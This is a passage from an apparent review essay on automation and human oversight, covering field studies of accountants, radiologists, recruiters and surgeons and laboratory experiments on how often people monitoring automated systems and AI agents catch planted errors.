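Investigators who rely on documents are likely to find more cases in which officials knew of a problem and failed to act than cases in which nobody noticed it, whatever the true proportions. An official who objects leaves an email or a legal opinion, and one who conceals the objection may also leave a trail, but someone to whom the question never occurred writes nothing down. Testimony can bias findings the other way, because a witness who says she was unaware of a problem is in less trouble than one who admits she knew. Robodebt's investigators had enough documents to reject some claims of ignorance, but the Michigan court had to leave open even who had received Geskey's warnings.

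The inquiries provide almost no evidence on skill erosion, since none of them tested what staff could do before and after automation. Robodebt might have provided a chance to do so. When its online system failed, the department brought in large numbers of temporary workers to deal with enquiries, but nobody seems to have checked whether they could trace a person's real fortnightly earnings as the old compliance officers had done.

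## Fieldwork in workplaces: accounting, radiology, hiring and surgery

In 2015 a Finnish accounting firm stopped using software that did some of its accountants' work, because its managers wanted fewer computer systems. The accountants turned out to be unable to do part of their work without it. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the episode. In 2023 Rinta-Kahila and colleagues added more interviews and a model of how the skill had disappeared.

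### An accounting firm that withdrew its software

The firm, pseudonym AccComp, has nearly 1,000 employees and handles the accounts of many other companies. It had trouble with fixed asset accounting, which tracks how buildings, machines and other long-lasting property lose value. This is notoriously hard in Finland because a company's accounts and its tax return can treat the same asset differently.

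Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. Its accounts spread the cost evenly over ten years, while in this simplified example the tax rules let it deduct 25 per cent of the remaining value each year. In the first year it deducts €25,000 for tax but only €10,000 in its accounts, a gap of €15,000. In the second year it deducts €18,750 for tax and €10,000 in its accounts, so the total gap grows to €23,750. An accountant has to record the gap every year and assign it to the right asset. If nobody does, the books stop matching the tax return, and after a few years with hundreds of assets it is very hard to find out why.

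Specialised software took over this work in 2008. The accountants entered each asset's price and a method of depreciation, and the software calculated the figures, tracked the gaps and produced a report laid out like the tax office's form. It also suggested answers to questions that the tax office was likely to ask. Errors in the reports, which had been frequent, almost disappeared.

When the firm moved to one general accounting system in 2015, the accountants had to go back to doing the calculations in Excel. They had asked for certain features in the new system, but they didn't know everything the old software did, so they couldn't ask for all they needed. One accountant recalled the firm deciding to leave out a "luxury feature", which was the function that assigned the gaps to the assets. Months later, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets did not match, and the firm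 had to hire consultants from the old software's maker to trace and correct the errors.

The accountants recovered the skill partly by opening past client records in the old software, copying its reports into Excel and working out how it had reached each figure. They also studied tax law, solved example cases together and wrote manuals for their colleagues. Managers made outside training compulsory. Previously only one "key user" had been required to attend, and that person left the firm soon after it decided to drop the software. By mid-2017, two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

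The researchers came across this by chance. In November 2016 they were interviewing 13 employees about automation in general when three experienced accountants said they were struggling without the software. By September 2020 the researchers had conducted 25 interviews with 16 people, including two from the software's maker and one from the national association of accounting firms. Nobody tested the accountants' skills, so the evidence rests largely on what the interviewees remembered. However, clients themselves noticed one consequence, the missed assignments.

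The case is weaker evidence of lost skill than it first appears, because some of the accountants had little skill to lose. Only four employees experienced the problem first-hand. The 2023 paper includes an accountant it calls Amy among the four and says she had experience of standard cases. But judging by the dates and lengths of the interviews, she is also the person who, according to the 2018 paper, had never done this work before the software arrived. The remark that opens the 2023 paper, about not contemplating "the deep origin of things" once a task runs automatically, also seems to be hers. Sue, who had been at the firm for 15 years, is the clearest case of someone who had the skill and lost it.

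### How the skill faded without anyone noticing

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues divide careful work on such a task into three parts. Activity awareness means knowing the task's steps and what happens in each. Competence maintenance means keeping up with the rules behind the task, and output assessment means checking the result before it goes out.

All three weakened at AccComp. The software could show how it had reached any figure, but the accountants seldom used this feature. Amy often paid little attention at internal training sessions because the software would apply any new tax rules anyway. Another accountant, Mary, pasted the software's suggested replies into her answers to the tax office with little thought, although the accountants were legally responsible for what they submitted.

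The 2023 paper connects these changes in a causal loop diagram. A plus sign means that two things rise or fall together, and a minus sign means that one falls as the other rises. A loop with an odd number of minus signs tends to counteract a change, while a loop with an even number amplifies it.

| Loop | Chain of effects | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Mindfulness | Burden of the task →(+) careful work →(+) skill →(−) burden | Corrects itself |
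| Reliance | Burden →(+) reliance on software →(−) burden | Corrects itself |
| Individual skill erosion | Reliance →(+) complacency →(−) careful work →(+) skill →(−) burden →(+) reliance | Feeds itself |
| Organisational skill erosion | Reliance →(+) the firm's performance →(+) managers' complacency →(−) enforcement of training →(+) careful work →(+) skill →(−) burden →(+) reliance | Feeds itself |

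Software makes a hard task easier at once, while practice takes years to do so, so busy people naturally choose the software. If it works well, accountants relax and stop attending to the task. Managers see each accountant getting more work done and have no obvious reason to insist on training in a task nobody does by hand.

The accountants could not notice the loss because nothing they did depended on the missing skill. Their reports were correct, and the tax office had stopped complaining. Their managers could have checked for the loss, but they only encouraged people to attend training and never assessed anyone's knowledge of fixed assets. "All was well as long as we had FAMSyst in use," said John, the team leader, using the software's pseudonym. John understood the task well when he managed the move to the software in 2008, so a lack of knowledge among managers was not the cause, at least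 at the beginning.

The diagram leaves unclear how losing skill would make anyone rely on the software more, until somebody thinks about going back to manual work. It uses a single variable for the burden of the task, but nobody feels the extra burden of having less skill while the software is running. The diagram is based on an existing pattern in management theory called "shifting the burden". Professional accountants who reviewed it found it understandable and relevant, but nobody has measured how strong any of its links are.

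AccComp also illustrates how skill can erode while the assumptions encoded in software stay current. The software's maker revised its interpretation of tax law whenever the law changed, so the firm's reports were correct while it kept the software, even though its accountants had stopped thinking about those rules. The harm came when the firm gave up the software and no longer had the maker's staff to think about the rules for it.

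### Unreliable software that made accountants think

At a second Finnish accounting firm, new software initially had the opposite effect. For *Transition to Human-AI Work*, Ruissalo, who also worked on the 2023 AccComp paper, followed the firm from January 2020 to December 2021 and conducted 66 interviews. The firm was developing a machine-learning system to process suppliers' invoices by predicting the bookkeeping account and value-added tax rate for each one.

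The data scientists who built the system had watched accountants at work only a couple of times, briefly, and at first did not understand why accountants treated similar invoices differently. When the system went into limited use in September 2020, errors were common, and it even marked some wrong entries as certain to be correct. Accountants had to check anything that had the slightest chance of being wrong. This was tedious, but it made them think about why they recorded each invoice as they did, and their explanations helped the data scientists fix the model.

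By March 2021 the critical faults were gone. The accountants now examined individual invoices only when the system's confidence fell below a threshold. They approved the other entries later, from a report that listed the values but not the source invoices. Some wondered whether they had begun to take the system's suggestions for granted. The newest recruits saw it as another panel on the screen and did not recognise it as a separate system. Bowker and Star describe classifications becoming infrastructure in this way, and here the process took less than a year.

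Ruissalo concludes that the change removes an informal source of practice and may erode skill. He did not measure the accountants' skill or how many errors they missed, so the loss of skill remains a reasonable prediction. He found that the accountants were doing the same narrow job faster, although managers often hope automation will free people for more demanding work.

### Radiologists and results that came without reasons

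Radiologists at a large American teaching hospital disagreed with their software most of the time and usually ignored it, although the accountants' experience suggests that people question software that disagrees with them. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) draws on more than 500 hours of observing these radiologists over ten months from January 2019, records of over 1,000 diagnoses, and 33 interviews.

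The 40 radiologists worked in three departments, each with its own AI tool. In all three, they formed a judgement before clicking to see the tool's result, which came with no explanation.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | CT scans with many thin slices and adjustable contrast | Mammograms, sometimes with ultrasound | One X-ray of the hand, compared with a textbook |
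| Doubt before seeing the AI result | High | High | Lower |
| Workload | Heavy | Over 100 patients a day, under three minutes each | Seven or eight cases a day, among 40 to 50 other diagnoses |
| Usual response when the AI disagreed | Investigated, and often changed the diagnosis | Glanced at the marked area and dismissed it | Looked at the same images again and kept the original judgement |

Whenever the tool marked a spot that the lung specialists had not, they went back to the scan, zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices and compared it with earlier scans. One radiologist rejected one of three such spots and added the other two to his report. Lebovitz and colleagues call this checking AI interrogation. The tool's output never included reasons for its marks, but the radiologists could themselves check whether a mark made sense.

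The breast specialists had spent years looking at marks on harmless calcium deposits and old scars, and one said she would "blow so many things off". Those assessing bone age could not see what justified their tool's precision. It reported ages such as 11 years and 8 months, while their textbook went up in steps of a year. When the tool disagreed with them, they had only the same X-ray and textbook to consult.

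The paper suggests three things may explain the difference between departments: whether the tool reduced the radiologists' doubt, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could examine. All three are plausible, and time alone can't explain the results for bone age. But the departments differed in several ways at once, so observing them cannot show which difference mattered most.

In the cases Lebovitz and colleagues describe from the breast and bone-age departments, radiologists mostly stuck to their own judgement, so the decision was about as human as it would have been without the tool. Lebovitz and colleagues call use in these departments "unengaged" and argue that it is close to automation, but that description would fit radiologists who accepted results without thinking. It is also not clear that the radiologists were wrong to rely on their own judgement, because the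 researchers did not have long-term records of the patients' health and could not tell whose judgement was better.

Even the lung specialists were checking outputs, not re-examining the assumptions that produced them. The bone-age specialists came closer to doing that. Two of them wondered aloud whether the tool was relying on the wrist bones, a method they would have disagreed with. Neither could find out, because the hospital had not installed the available feature for highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced a result.

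These observations date from 2019, and radiologists now have better tools. Knowable Magazine describes AI as a colleague that matches or exceeds human physicians' performance, which means radiologists lose more by ignoring it. Distrust remains, though. In the Radiological Society of North America's 2025 press release *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard says "we're stuck between distrust and dependence".

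### Experts and developers in hiring, banking and sales

The radiologists received finished tools, but the recruiters in a study of hiring were present while developers built theirs. Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2021), in *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, observed the project for two years at a large international organisation. The developers initially intended to exclude recruiters, believing that an algorithm could discover from data what makes a good candidate. But a system built without recruiters' input risked being irrelevant to their work. During the project, both groups began to reflect on how they knew what they claimed to know. The developers repeatedly removed the recruiters' expertise and put it back, and the project ended with a practice that combined the algorithm with that expertise.

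This is good evidence that building a pipeline can make people re-examine their assumptions. But people raised the questions while they were still deciding what the system should do, and a recruiter who joins five years later will not have taken part in those arguments.

Working together doesn't guarantee that managers and data scientists ask each other's questions. *AI in the Garbage Cans*, by Joshi and Chakraborty, draws on 600 hours of observation and 67 interviews at three large banks between 2018 and 2020. Managers started from a problem and looked for a solution, while data scientists started from patterns in the data and looked for a problem that the patterns might solve. At the invented bank with the payslip rule, a data scientist might find that certain applicants' incomes jump every April without wondering what they do for a living, while a lending manager who knows about roofers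 might never see the pattern. The paper uses the observations mainly as the basis for a simulation, so it gives few details of what happened at the banks.

Experts can also lose a dispute over an algorithm by avoiding open disagreement. *Make Way for the Algorithms* (Pachidi, Berends and colleagues, 2021) describes the sales organisation of a telecommunications company where data scientists introduced an algorithm to predict which customers were likely to buy. The account managers had relied on what they learned from dealing with customers. They disliked the change but pretended to comply instead of opposing it openly, and so unintentionally helped bring about its full implementation.

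The paper explains this through what it calls a regime of knowing, an organisation's shared understanding of what is worth knowing, how to learn it and who has the authority to decide. The account managers thought they were protecting the old regime by pretending to follow the predictions while quietly phoning other people. But this gave their managers the impression that the predictions worked. If the account managers had said which predictions were wrong and why, their managers would have had something to investigate. Instead, the company replaced one kind of knowledge with another without properly testing the two against each other.

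This differs from normalisation because the account managers had doubts throughout. As with Robodebt, people in the organisation knew of objections that never fully influenced the decision. The Robodebt officials had an interest in suppressing the objections, whereas the account managers kept their own objections quiet. An outsider who looked only at the company's official use of the algorithm could easily have mistaken their silence for agreement.

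### Trainee surgeons who watched instead of operating

In open surgery, a senior surgeon needs an assistant. Trainees begin by holding tissue out of the way and take on harder parts of the operation as they improve. In robotic surgery, the senior surgeon controls the instruments from a console and can do most of the operation without a trainee's help.

Beane (2019), in *Shadow Learning*, compared how trainees learned open and robotic surgery. He observed surgery at five sites over two years and interviewed people at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. The usual way of learning worked well for open surgery. In robotic surgery, trainees had such a small role that only a minority became competent.

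The surgical trainees who succeeded bent the rules of their training. They specialised in robotic technique early, at the expense of general surgical training. They rehearsed away from patients, for example with videos and simulators, although the profession valued realistic practice more. They also found chances to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision, which hospital policy discouraged. Nobody punished them, but this way of learning produced a group of highly specialised surgeons and too few experts to meet demand.

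This is some of the best field evidence on failure to acquire skill, because Beane could compare trainees learning with and without the robot in the same profession. It provides little evidence about skill erosion, because the senior surgeons kept operating and presumably kept their skills. Studies of colonoscopy examine whether doctors lose an ability they already have. The surgical robot also does not make decisions. It reduced trainees' practice by letting one person do work that used to take two, and any tool that does so could have the same effect.

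AccComp's software took over the task from both experienced and new accountants, so eventually nobody in the team could teach it. A hospital still has senior surgeons who can see that a trainee is struggling. But handing the controls to a trainee makes the operation slower and perhaps riskier for the patient. If senior surgeons keep the controls, the resulting shortage of experts comes years later and affects other surgeons' patients. AccComp's managers faced a milder version of this trade-off when deciding whether an accountant should spend an afternoon in training or on a client's accounts.

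### How people who build models handle assumptions

The trainees and account managers had to adapt to a system that others had chosen, but the people who build models have more power to change the assumptions in them. For *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 practitioners, including engineers, data scientists and managers, about how they find and handle assumptions, and asked them to analyse passages from the documentation of three large language models.

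Practitioners mostly looked for assumptions when a result surprised them. A technical lead said their team takes certain things for granted and builds a model. If the model does much better than expected, they go back and check the data for problems, such as a variable that gives away the answer. Another interviewee called this an "innocent until proven guilty mindset".

People with this habit catch some assumptions but reliably miss others. The invented bank's data scientists would investigate if its model predicted defaults almost perfectly, but not if it performed about as well as expected while refusing nearly every roofer. The assumption about steady income could pass every check because it never produces a result that anyone finds odd.

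Some assumptions are so basic that practitioners hardly treat them as open to question. One developer said the most basic was that numbers can model human behaviour, because otherwise there would be no work to do. Others found they had too little time to check all their assumptions about their data.

Practitioners also recorded assumptions haphazardly. Some put them in a separate section of a requirements document, and others noted them in a change log. They rarely updated these records after acting on an assumption. One technical lead described rewriting an assumption several times to make it simple and clear, and later forgetting what they had originally meant. Normalisation could begin this way. The bank's file might contain the sentence "income is annualised from three payslips" long after anyone remembers that it was a compromise to keep the form short.

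Attempts to make assumptions measurable sometimes hid them. A designer who worked with state organisations described a questionnaire that scored an AI system's risks, after which the team had to write a plan to control them. Colleagues objected that even a horrific system could pass if it came with a plan. A machine-learning scientist replaced numerical confidence scores with "high", "medium" and "low" because users would read too much into the difference between 0.95 and 0.97. Users then had to guess what "high" meant.

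Mothilal and colleagues propose writing down each assumption together with the conclusion it is supposed to support. They take an example from the documentation of PaLM 2, a Google language model. Its developers answered "No" to a question on a form about whether they had given priority to any groups when choosing people to label data. If they wanted an inclusive group of labellers, that answer depends on the assumption that favouring no group is enough to produce one. Once someone writes this assumption beside the aim, a colleague can ask whether favouring no group would achieve it.

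The researchers selected the 22 interviewees from 52 people who had volunteered for a study about assumptions. The interviewees probably think about the subject more than most people in their jobs, so a typical team may well be less careful. But they described their work, and the researchers did not observe it. The study also had no comparison group, such as people who write lending manuals, who may be just as likely to forget why a rule exists.

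### What prompted people to ask questions

In nearly all these workplaces, people started asking questions after they noticed a disagreement or a failure. Radiologists noticed disagreements because they had to make their own judgement before seeing the tool's. AccComp's accountants never calculated their own figures, so they had nothing to compare with the software's. At the second accounting firm, people asked fewer questions as errors became less frequent. Because software errors are one of the main things that prompt questions, it is harder to have both reliable software and inquisitive staff.

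Access to explanations seems to have mattered less than having independent evidence and a reason to look at it. AccComp's accountants could have looked up an explanation for any figure but hardly ever did. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think that knowing the explanations were there made the accountants more comfortable relying on the software. The lung specialists had no explanations, but they could check a result on detailed scans.

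More time would probably have helped the breast specialists, who had less than three minutes for each patient. It would have done little for colleagues assessing bone age, because they had only one X-ray to look at and had already examined it. Lack of time was not the main problem for AccComp's accountants either. The software saved them a good deal of time, but the firm filled it with other work.

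It matters whether operators have the authority to overrule a result and whether they can change the tool. The radiologists could all overrule a result but could not change the tool, because American regulators require further approval before an approved system can change. The accountants who tested the invoice system could do both, by rejecting its entries and telling the data scientists what was wrong with the model. Once the system was in full use, accountants could still correct its entries or switch it off for a client, but they no longer had regular discussions with its developers.

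This helps explain why it matters who builds a system. The recruiters and developers in the hiring project could question an assumption and change it in the same week. Buying from an outside company makes that harder, though AccComp's supplier kept its rules up to date better than the accountants probably would have. A supplier will follow changes in tax law because all its customers need the updates, but it is less likely to notice a change at one customer, such as a bank that has started lending to roofers.

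A few workplaces are enough to disprove a sweeping claim. The AccComp case shows that providing explanations does not by itself keep people's skills up, and the study of breast specialists shows that people do not always defer to a computer. These studies can't establish how common either pattern is, and AccComp became a case study because something had already gone wrong there. Only Beane compared similar people doing the same work with and without the technology over the same period, so the studies leave open whether people in automated workplaces question their assumptions less than people in manual ones.

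Except for the interviews with practitioners, all this fieldwork predates the everyday use of generative AI. The systems studied produced a number, a mark on a scan or a completed form, and users could not ask them follow-up questions. A bone-age specialist could now ask a language model which bones it had considered and get a fluent answer. This would help if the answer accurately described how the model had reached its result and the specialist checked it against the X-ray. Otherwise, the answer might only reassure the specialist, just as the explanations at AccComp reassured the accountants without their having to read them.

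## Laboratory experiments on people who monitor automation

Laboratory experiments are one way to find out whether people who miss a software error would have caught it if they had done the work by hand. This is usually impossible to tell when an accountant or a radiologist misses an error on the job. In the standard design, people supervise a simulated system that is usually right. The experimenter plants faults, counts how many each person notices, and compares the results with those of people who work without the software or whose software fails in a different pattern.

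### Faults planted in simulated flights

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simple aircraft simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while software watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some participants, the software detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

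After about 20 minutes, people whose software performed consistently were missing far more malfunctions than those whose software performed variably. In Parasuraman and Manzey's later review, the average detection rates were 33 per cent with consistent software and 82 per cent with variable software. When participants only had to monitor, they detected malfunctions very well with either kind. The faults were therefore easy enough to see, but people with other work stopped looking for them.

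One possible explanation for the poor monitoring was that the automated task sat at the edge of the screen, away from the steering. A follow-up experiment with 12 people moved it to the centre. For half of them, the software detected 87.5 per cent of malfunctions throughout, while for the other half the rate alternated between 87.5 and 56.25 per cent. People with the consistent software still monitored it poorly.

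*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that included a group working without an automated aid, which she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Eighty students followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Skitka's team had told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

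| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events with correct advice | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Missing an unannounced event is an error of omission, and following a wrong instruction is an error of commission. All but one of the students with the aid followed at least one of the six wrong instructions, and 23 per cent followed all six. The students underestimated the aid's reliability, estimating that it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent, so excessive faith in the aid doesn't explain well why they followed its wrong instructions.

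Students with the aid still did better overall, probably by more than the table shows. The totals add up only if the unaided group received full marks on the six events with wrong instructions, presumably because those students were given no instructions to follow. An organisation that cared only about the total number of errors would have bought the aid, but one that cared mainly about the rare events the aid missed might not have.

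### Ten wrong decisions in a thousand

Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions, 10 of them wrong, and the people monitoring it notice errors at the rates in these experiments.

| Monitors | Detection rate | Wrong decisions caught | Wrong decisions let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues, consistent software | 33% | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, variable software | 82% | 8.2 | 1.8 |
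| Skitka, aid that fails to announce the event | 59% | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| Skitka, no aid | 97% | 9.7 | 0.3 |

These numbers probably won't hold at a bank or benefits agency. The simulated faults were much more frequent than one in a hundred, and people tend to miss more of what they rarely see. The faults were also visible to anyone who looked, unlike a wrongly refused loan. But a loan officer could do better than a student in a simulator because she doesn't have to operate a joystick at the same time, can spend ten minutes on a file, and may have to answer for the decision.

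The table also leaves out correct decisions that a monitor wrongly overturns. If she overturned 5 per cent of the 990 correct decisions, she would create about 50 errors while fixing at most 10.

### More automation and worse failures

Skitka's aid gave people instructions, but other software only displays information. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch and her colleagues examined whether the degree of automation matters by combining 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees.

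The degree of automation depends partly on which stage of the work the software performs. At the invented bank, software could highlight irregular payslips (gathering information), estimate the chance of default (analysing it), recommend a refusal (choosing an action) or send the letter (carrying it out). The degree is higher when the software performs a later stage or leaves the person less say within a stage, for example by acting unless she objects instead of offering her a list of options.

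For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of the system from least to most automated. They then ranked the versions by how well people performed with them, treating two versions as tied unless the difference in performance was statistically significant. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 when they match perfectly to −1 when one reverses the other.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
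|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation went with better routine work and worse performance after a breakdown. The researchers called this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their method uses ranks, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size. The second row also covers how well people took over from software that had visibly stopped. Missed errors, such as those in Skitka's experiment, count towards the third row, where the results were more mixed. Situation awareness, which means knowing what the system is doing and what state it is in, was lower with more automation in five of the 11 experiments, unaffected in four, and higher in two.

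The trade-off looked much steeper in the six experiments comparing software that analyses information with software that chooses an action. Tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. This suggests that an organisation might keep most of the benefit by letting software analyse each case and leaving the choice to a person. However, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same group of researchers in Berlin, so the −0.90 is preliminary but worth testing further.

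### Students and professionals

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect on licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant control room. The crews carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of software support. With more automation, their situation awareness rose and they handled failures no worse.

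Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not tested a failure of the automation. The fault introduced was a valve in the plant that would not close. The software that guided crews through the procedure kept working, so it is not surprising that more automation did no harm. They also objected that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings mattered rather than what the readings were, and that eight crews per condition may have been too few to detect a difference. The crews did report feeling more out of the loop with more automation.

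The point about the valve is convincing, because the payslip rule is a fault in the software's own reasoning and the nuclear experiment included no such fault. But Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in realistic settings, and they leave open how far the effect applies to real work. Neither side has shown what happens when software misleads an experienced crew.

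There is better evidence that wrong advice misleads professionals when they read medical images. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
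|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions did not come from a real AI product, and a hospital would soon stop using software that was wrong on 30 per cent of cases. Dratsch's radiologists had also seen only a short run of perfect suggestions, whereas the breast specialists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed had learned over years to dismiss most of their tool's marks.

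### Recent experiments with AI systems

Since 2025, experimenters have adapted the design to language models that write code and essays or carry out multi-step tasks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent and six short Python tasks. One task was to total a customer's approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check despite a hidden defect in two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Because the researchers controlled the defects, the results depend less than usual on how good the underlying model was.

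Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39 per cent. In 79 per cent of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent and beginners 17 per cent, but people who often used AI agents did no better than those who seldom did. The success rate ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another, so any single detection rate depends as much on the planted faults as on the people looking for them. Professionals also seem to be reassured when code passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents assumed such code was correct.

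Dissanayake and colleagues also found that participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If this holds up, a visible error makes people alert for a few minutes at most. But the 11 tasks came from six people, and the two counts add up to 13 catches, while the paper's figure for all hidden defects that followed a visible failure (40 per cent of 35) gives 14. If the missing catch belongs with the 11, their rate doubles to 18 per cent.

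Experts reviewing AI judgements in their own field did about as well as these programmers. *EduPanel* (2026) tested a system in which three language-model agents rate videos of teaching. Experts caught 44 per cent of the errors that the researchers had planted in the ratings, and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They caught 55 per cent of four-point errors but only 29 per cent of two-point errors. At these overall rates, an expert who reviewed 1,000 ratings with 10 errors would object to about 103 ratings, and only four or five of those objections would be right. A manager who saw that record might reasonably start ignoring the expert's objections.

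*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that suggestions from publicly available language models helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased suggestions eliminated much of the benefit.

People don't always follow wrong advice, however. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy with the general public on a task in which they identified an object, received advice, and could then change their answer. The researchers counted a switch to wrong AI advice as automation bias, and found it in fewer than 10 per cent of cases in both groups, whereas Skitka's students followed 65 per cent of wrong instructions. The tasks differ too much to compare directly, but one plausible reason for the gap is that people in the newer experiment had already committed to an answer, as the radiologists at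 Lebovitz's hospital did before looking at their tool's result.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, and when they viewed AI favourably.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) tracked errors during real work, in three X-ray experiments that a person ran with a team of AI agents. Errors that the person caught in others' work made up 18 per cent of all the errors the team corrected in the first experiment, 8 per cent in the second and 18 per cent in the third. The agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the person checked whether results made physical sense. Nobody planted these errors, so the number that the whole team missed is unknown.

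### Short sessions and frequent faults

Critics of this research object that participants spend an hour or two with an unfamiliar system and face few consequences for mistakes. Defenders usually reply that people in the 1993 experiment grew complacent within 20 minutes. That suggests the effect doesn't need years to appear, but it doesn't show whether the effect changes over years. A loan officer might become more careful after a few embarrassing mistakes, or she might never hear about her mistakes and check less and less.

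Experimenters also plant faults implausibly often. Skitka's aid was wrong in 12 of 100 events, and Dissanayake's agent wrote faulty code in four of six tasks. Frequent faults should make people more suspicious, so experiments like these may well overstate how many errors people catch in ordinary work.

When faults are rare, it can be sensible not to look for them. Suppose a careful check costs £5 of an officer's time and a wrong decision costs £500. If one decision in 20 is wrong, the expected loss is £25 per decision, and checking saves money even if the officer catches only a third of the errors. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the expected loss is 50p, and checking every case wastes money. Some of what experimenters count as complacency would therefore be good judgement in a workplace where the software is very reliable and mistakes cost little. This defence doesn't hold if the officer cannot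 know how often the software is wrong.

### Wrong outputs and wrong assumptions

Nearly all these experiments test whether people notice that one output is wrong, and very few test whether they re-examine an assumption behind many outputs. *Doing AI* (Meyer, 2024) describes how people decide whether to automate a decision, which data to use, how to prepare the data and what to do with the results. In a monitoring experiment, the experimenter has normally made these choices before the participants arrive, and nobody asks the participants about them.

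A partial exception is the 2011 experiment in which users of a fixed checklist missed weaknesses that were not on it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It reports three small studies of an agent that browses the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six runs the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and three of the six participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, although residents could pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because the interface prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

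The second study used finished runs of the agent with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that is now well out of date. One display listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognised 65 per cent of the wrong answers as wrong with this list, and 39 per cent with a flowchart of the agent's steps. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the steps looked reasonable. Each display came with different tasks, so the tasks shown with the list may have been easier. The researchers also wrote the lists by hand, so they had already found the assumptions for the participants.

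In the third study, participants used a new interface that stated requirements and assumptions. They found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate overall, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. These results are tentative because the study had so few participants, but they suggest that showing people an assumption doesn't ensure that they question it.

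Even these studies concern an assumption behind one answer, whereas the bank's payslip rule affects every seasonal worker who applies. The same detection rate can have different results when errors share a cause. If a monitor has a 33 per cent chance of catching each of ten unrelated errors, the chance that she misses all ten is 0.67¹⁰, or about 2 per cent. Now suppose that all ten come from the payslip rule, and that a third of monitors question the rule and catch every error while the rest accept it and catch none. The average monitor still catches about three errors, but two-thirds of monitors miss all ten. A second reviewer with the same training would not help much, because she would probably accept the rule too.

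Shared errors could also be easier to find than unrelated ones, since ten refused roofers form a pattern. An experiment could test this by giving people several hundred loan files to review over a few days. Half the reviewers would have the payslip rule in their software, and the rest would have it in a printed handbook. Halfway through, the experimenter would start adding files from seasonal workers and record how long it took before anyone asked whether the rule still made sense.

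## Experiments that take the tool away

Experiments that withdraw a tool are easy to misread, because people can do badly without it for different reasons. Suppose the invented bank's software broke down for a month and its loan officers had to assess households by hand. One officer might have been good at this ten years ago but forgotten how. Another might have joined after the software arrived and never learned. A third might still know how, but give up on awkward files sooner because she has got used to instant answers. All three would get similar scores on a test of unaided performance (how well someone does the task without the tool), yet people often cite all of these experiments as evidence that automation makes people forget.

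### How fast unused skills fade

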